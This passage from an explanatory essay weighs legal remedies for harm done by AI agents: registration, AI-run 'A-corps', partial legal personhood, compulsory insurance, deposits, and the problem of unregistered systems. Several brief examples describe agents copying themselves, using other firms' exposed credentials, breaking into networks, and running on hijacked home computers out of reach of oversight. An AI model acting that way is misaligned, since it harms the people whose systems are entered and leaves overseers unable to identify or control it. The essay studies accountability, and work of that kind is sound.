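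Those records would be valuable evidence, but the agent owes them to its own user. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* similarly emphasises the agent's duty to act in its user's interest. The borrower isn't the user of the servicer's system. A registry for people in her position would also have to let non-users look up who was responsible for a system that harmed them.

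Registration still works when a program has many copies, because it identifies a credential and not a particular program. In the earlier example of the muddled tyre order, the wholesaler's agent could refuse to deal until the broker's agent showed a registration number. If the broker ran seventeen copies under that number, the wholesaler wouldn't need to know which one placed the order, because the same firm would answer for all of them. An investigator might still need to know which copy made the mistake to prove what went wrong, so the records would have to distinguish between copies.

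A number can also lead to the wrong person. Dickinson Wright lists the use of exposed credentials among the things OpenAI's agents did to other organisations. An agent that finds another firm's credential could trade under that firm's name, and the innocent firm would receive the claim. Banks deal with stolen cards by cancelling them quickly and limiting what the cardholder owes, and a registry would need similar measures.

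### Companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose going beyond registration by creating an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human.

Each A-corp would have a unique digital certificate. Its owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers to other AIs, such as permission to spend up to $500 on computing. A contract or payment would count as the A-corp's own only if it carried the certificate. In the story of the home assistant that made seventeen copies of itself, the certificate the copies had used would lead to a human owner, so nobody would need to decide whether there was one agent or eighteen.

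Arbel and colleagues accept that the owner of an AI system often couldn't have prevented the harm. They compare the owner to Walmart, which can't watch every employee all day. The law therefore punishes a violent employee as well as, or instead of, the employer, and they want it to be able to punish AI systems in the same way. A penalty only works on something that has stable goals and will try to avoid another penalty. They call picking out such agents "thick identification".

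They expect this to happen mostly through competition. An AI needs money and computing power for nearly any goal, and it would hold both through its A-corp. A manager that carelessly gave the certificate to an AI with different goals could lose everything, so managers would have reason to share control only with AIs they had checked. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money, and most of those that survived would act consistently enough for the threat of damages to make them careful.

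This argument is plausible for an A-corp that expects to trade for years. It works less well for one that is nearly bankrupt, or for an AI that needs to act only once. It also depends on some A-corps failing, and those may harm many people before they fail.

A more immediate problem is that the certificate identifies an agent only when the agent has a reason to use it. A lender or landlord can refuse to deal with an agent that doesn't present one. But an agent breaking into a neighbour's network wouldn't present its certificate, and without it the break-in wouldn't legally count as the A-corp's act. Investigators would have to trace the agent from the computers it ran on to the A-corp that had paid for them. This would be possible only if companies that rent out computing power had to record their customers' certificates. Arbel and colleagues do think governments could enforce their scheme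 through access to computing.

The borrower could be worse off with an A-corp than under present law. She can currently sue the servicer, which has $60 million. If the servicer put its optimiser into an A-corp with $1 million, she might have to show that the servicer could reasonably have prevented the wrongful sales before she could reach the other $59 million. An A-corp makes sense for a system with no accountable owner. If there is such an owner, claimants should be able to sue the A-corp as well as the owner.

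### Partial legal personhood

Leibo and colleagues would go further and let a court proceed against a system that no longer has a human owner. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that the law can take apart. An AI could, for example, have a duty to pay for harm and the capacity to make contracts without having the right to vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it is conscious. A court could seize an AI's operating funds or "arrest" its core software, just as maritime courts arrest ships.

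Seizing the funds seems much more promising than arresting the software. Arresting a ship keeps it in port, but a hundred copies of an arrested program may still be running elsewhere. An agent can't duplicate $10 million by copying itself, and every copy loses access when a court freezes the account. Leibo and colleagues would give each AI person an "address", which could be an entry in a register or a cryptographic key. If the key controls the money, it identifies the funds, which matter most to a claimant, however many copies of the agent can use it. But a court can't freeze money that only a key can move unless it obtains the key or an exchange cooperates.

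In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. The following year, more than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing this status, partly because they thought manufacturers would use it to avoid liability. By 2020 the Parliament had concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality. That was reasonable when every serious system had a company behind it, and it still is for systems that do.

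### Insurance and deposits

Courts can order a registered owner or an A-corp to pay, but either may lack the money. Compulsory insurance deals with this, and the best model is motor insurance. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then claim against the manufacturer or anyone else at fault.

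This rule shifts the work of finding a software flaw from the injured person to the insurer. A pedestrian with a broken leg can claim without identifying the flaw. An insurer with thousands of similar claims can afford experts, and can make the manufacturer pay if they find one. Under a similar rule for automated lending, the borrower would have to show only that the system had sold her car and that she wasn't in default. She could probably do that in a small-claims court.

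An insured car is also easy to identify by its number plate. Software would need a policy attached to a registration number or to the operator's account. The policy would have to cover every copy running under that number or account, because otherwise an operator could run a thousand copies while insuring only one.

The size of the cover matters as much as the duty to buy it. A 2020 European Parliament proposal, which never became law, would have imposed strict liability and compulsory insurance on operators of high-risk AI, with a limit of €1 million for damage to property and certain financial losses. If one operation harmed several people and their total compensation exceeded the limit, each would receive proportionately less. If the 200,000 borrowers shared €1 million, they would receive an average of €5 each.

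A legislator could instead require a deposit, which a court can draw on even if no insurer will offer a policy. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance a year of doing $1 million of harm. Average losses would be $10 million a year, but a deposit of $1 million for each agent would tie up $1 billion. If the company could otherwise earn an extra 8% a year on that money, the deposits would cost it $80 million a year. Insurance would cost less, at $10 million plus the insurer's expenses and profit, but much of that saving would disappear if one flaw could make all the agents fail together.

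None of these rules repairs every link.

| Rule | Links it repairs | Links it leaves broken |
|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Attribution, by banning one excuse | Breach, causation and remedy |
| EU product directive | Identification and attribution; breach and causation in part | Remedy, for purely financial loss |
| Vicarious liability | Attribution | Remedy, if the deployer can't pay |
| Colorado's division of fault | None; it settles each company's share | Remedy, if either company can't pay |
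| Joint liability | Remedy, if one defendant can pay | Breach, and most of causation |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Breach, for hacking | Causation and remedy |
| Senior-manager rules | Identification, inside a firm | Remedy, since regulators enforce them |
| Registration | Identification; attribution if the registrant is liable | Breach, causation and remedy |
| A-corps and partial personhood | Identification and attribution, if there is no owner | Remedy, beyond the system's own assets |
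| Compulsory insurance | Remedy, up to the limit | Breach and causation, unless the insurer pays without proof of fault |

Cars are safer to live among because the law combines several of these rules. A number plate identifies the vehicle, a register records its keeper, and insurance provides the money. The equivalent for the servicer's optimiser would be a registration number in every notice of sale, strict liability for selling the car of a borrower who wasn't in default, and enough insurance to cover the worst night of wrongful sales. The borrower would then have all five links, though the servicer's loans would cost more.

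### Scapegoats and shells

A company that has to name a responsible person may choose someone expendable. A servicer could make a junior employee its AI responsibility officer, give them no power over the optimiser, and blame them when it fails. A registry of AI systems could repeat the problem on a larger scale by filling up with people who are responsible in name only. In the 1990s, people on Sark, a Channel Island with a few hundred residents, held thousands of company directorships for a fee, often knowing almost nothing about the companies.

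Legislators can make it harder for a company to name a scapegoat by accepting only people with the power to switch the system off, and by limiting how many systems one person may register. Britain's financial regulators interview some candidates for senior roles and can reject those who seem unsuitable. If the company also remains liable, it gains much less from naming a scapegoat, because blaming the employee doesn't reduce what it owes the borrowers.

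Making an AI system liable creates another scapegoat. If a court could hold the optimiser at fault, jurors might assign it a share of the blame, as many wanted to in the mock trials, and the borrower would have to collect that share of the damages from a defendant with no money. Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to hold AI agents accountable "either in addition to or instead of their principals". Holding the agent accountable in addition to its principal answers the objection, but holding it accountable instead is safe only where no principal could have prevented the harm.

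Shell companies cause a similar problem without any scapegoat. The company with 1,000 agents could put each one into its own A-corp with $10,000. With about ten accidents expected a year, victims would lose $10 million and collect $100,000. Ordinary companies already use subsidiaries in this way, and courts only occasionally make the parent pay. A-corps would be cheaper to create and would need no human directors, so the practice could become much more common. Compulsory insurance is the most direct answer, because a policy that covers the harm would pay victims however little the A-corp owned. Insurers would also have a reason to ask a company why it needed 1,000 A-corps.

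### Useful systems that liability might stop

If companies must pay for more of the harm they cause, they will offer fewer systems, including some that would have been worth having. Suppose a tool that reads medical scans produces $100 of benefit and $30 of harm per patient. If its developer earns $40 per patient, it can pay for the harm and stay in business. If it earns only $25, because most of the benefit goes to patients and hospitals, full liability makes it withdraw a tool with a net benefit of $70 per patient. The usual argument that liability removes only harmful products assumes that makers are paid for most of the good they do.

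Blycha and colleagues see a related danger in strict liability. If companies can't practically manage or insure the risk, its size alone may stop them from using AI agents. Under SB 813, a California bill pending in 2025, courts would have presumed that a developer wasn't liable if a private body approved by the state had certified its system, though a victim could have rebutted this. The bill would have made developers' costs more predictable by weakening the breach link for everyone their systems harmed.

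The law can protect a useful product and still compensate the people that product harms. When lawsuits threatened to drive vaccine makers out of the American market in the 1980s, Congress created a fund, paid for by a small tax on each dose, that compensates people for certain injuries without proof of fault. Such a fund suits a product whose benefits are large and widely shared, such as the tool that reads scans. The case for protecting an optimiser that repossesses cars is much weaker, because the servicer keeps most of the gains.

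Liability can also help useful systems sell, since hospitals and lenders are more willing to buy a product when somebody will pay for its mistakes. Hawley predicts that developers who know they will be liable will "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their models. There is no good measurement yet of how much care any of these rules would add or how many products they would remove from the market.

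### Systems that never register

The people with the most harmful systems have the least reason to register them. Registration therefore depends on others refusing to deal with an unregistered system. A bank could refuse it an account, a cloud company could refuse to run it, and a court could refuse to enforce its contracts. These refusals would seriously hamper a system that sells translations but only slightly hamper one that steals passwords.

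The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki fears that companies run by algorithms would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that such a company would still want American customers and computing power, so the United States could demand proper registration in exchange for access. This reply is fairly convincing as long as large models need large data centres, because governments can find the owners. But Blycha and colleagues, citing research that Anthropic published in October 2026, warn that models may soon be able to copy themselves without using a data centre. A system running on thousands of hijacked home computers wouldn't need anyone's permission.

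In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, though this doesn't keep the vehicles off the road. The money comes from a levy on motor insurers, which insured drivers ultimately pay. The EU directive allows but does not require member states to set up similar schemes for people harmed by a product when no liable company is left to pay them. A levy on registered AI systems could pay for harm done by unregistered ones. It would have to stay small, because each increase would give operators more reason not to register.
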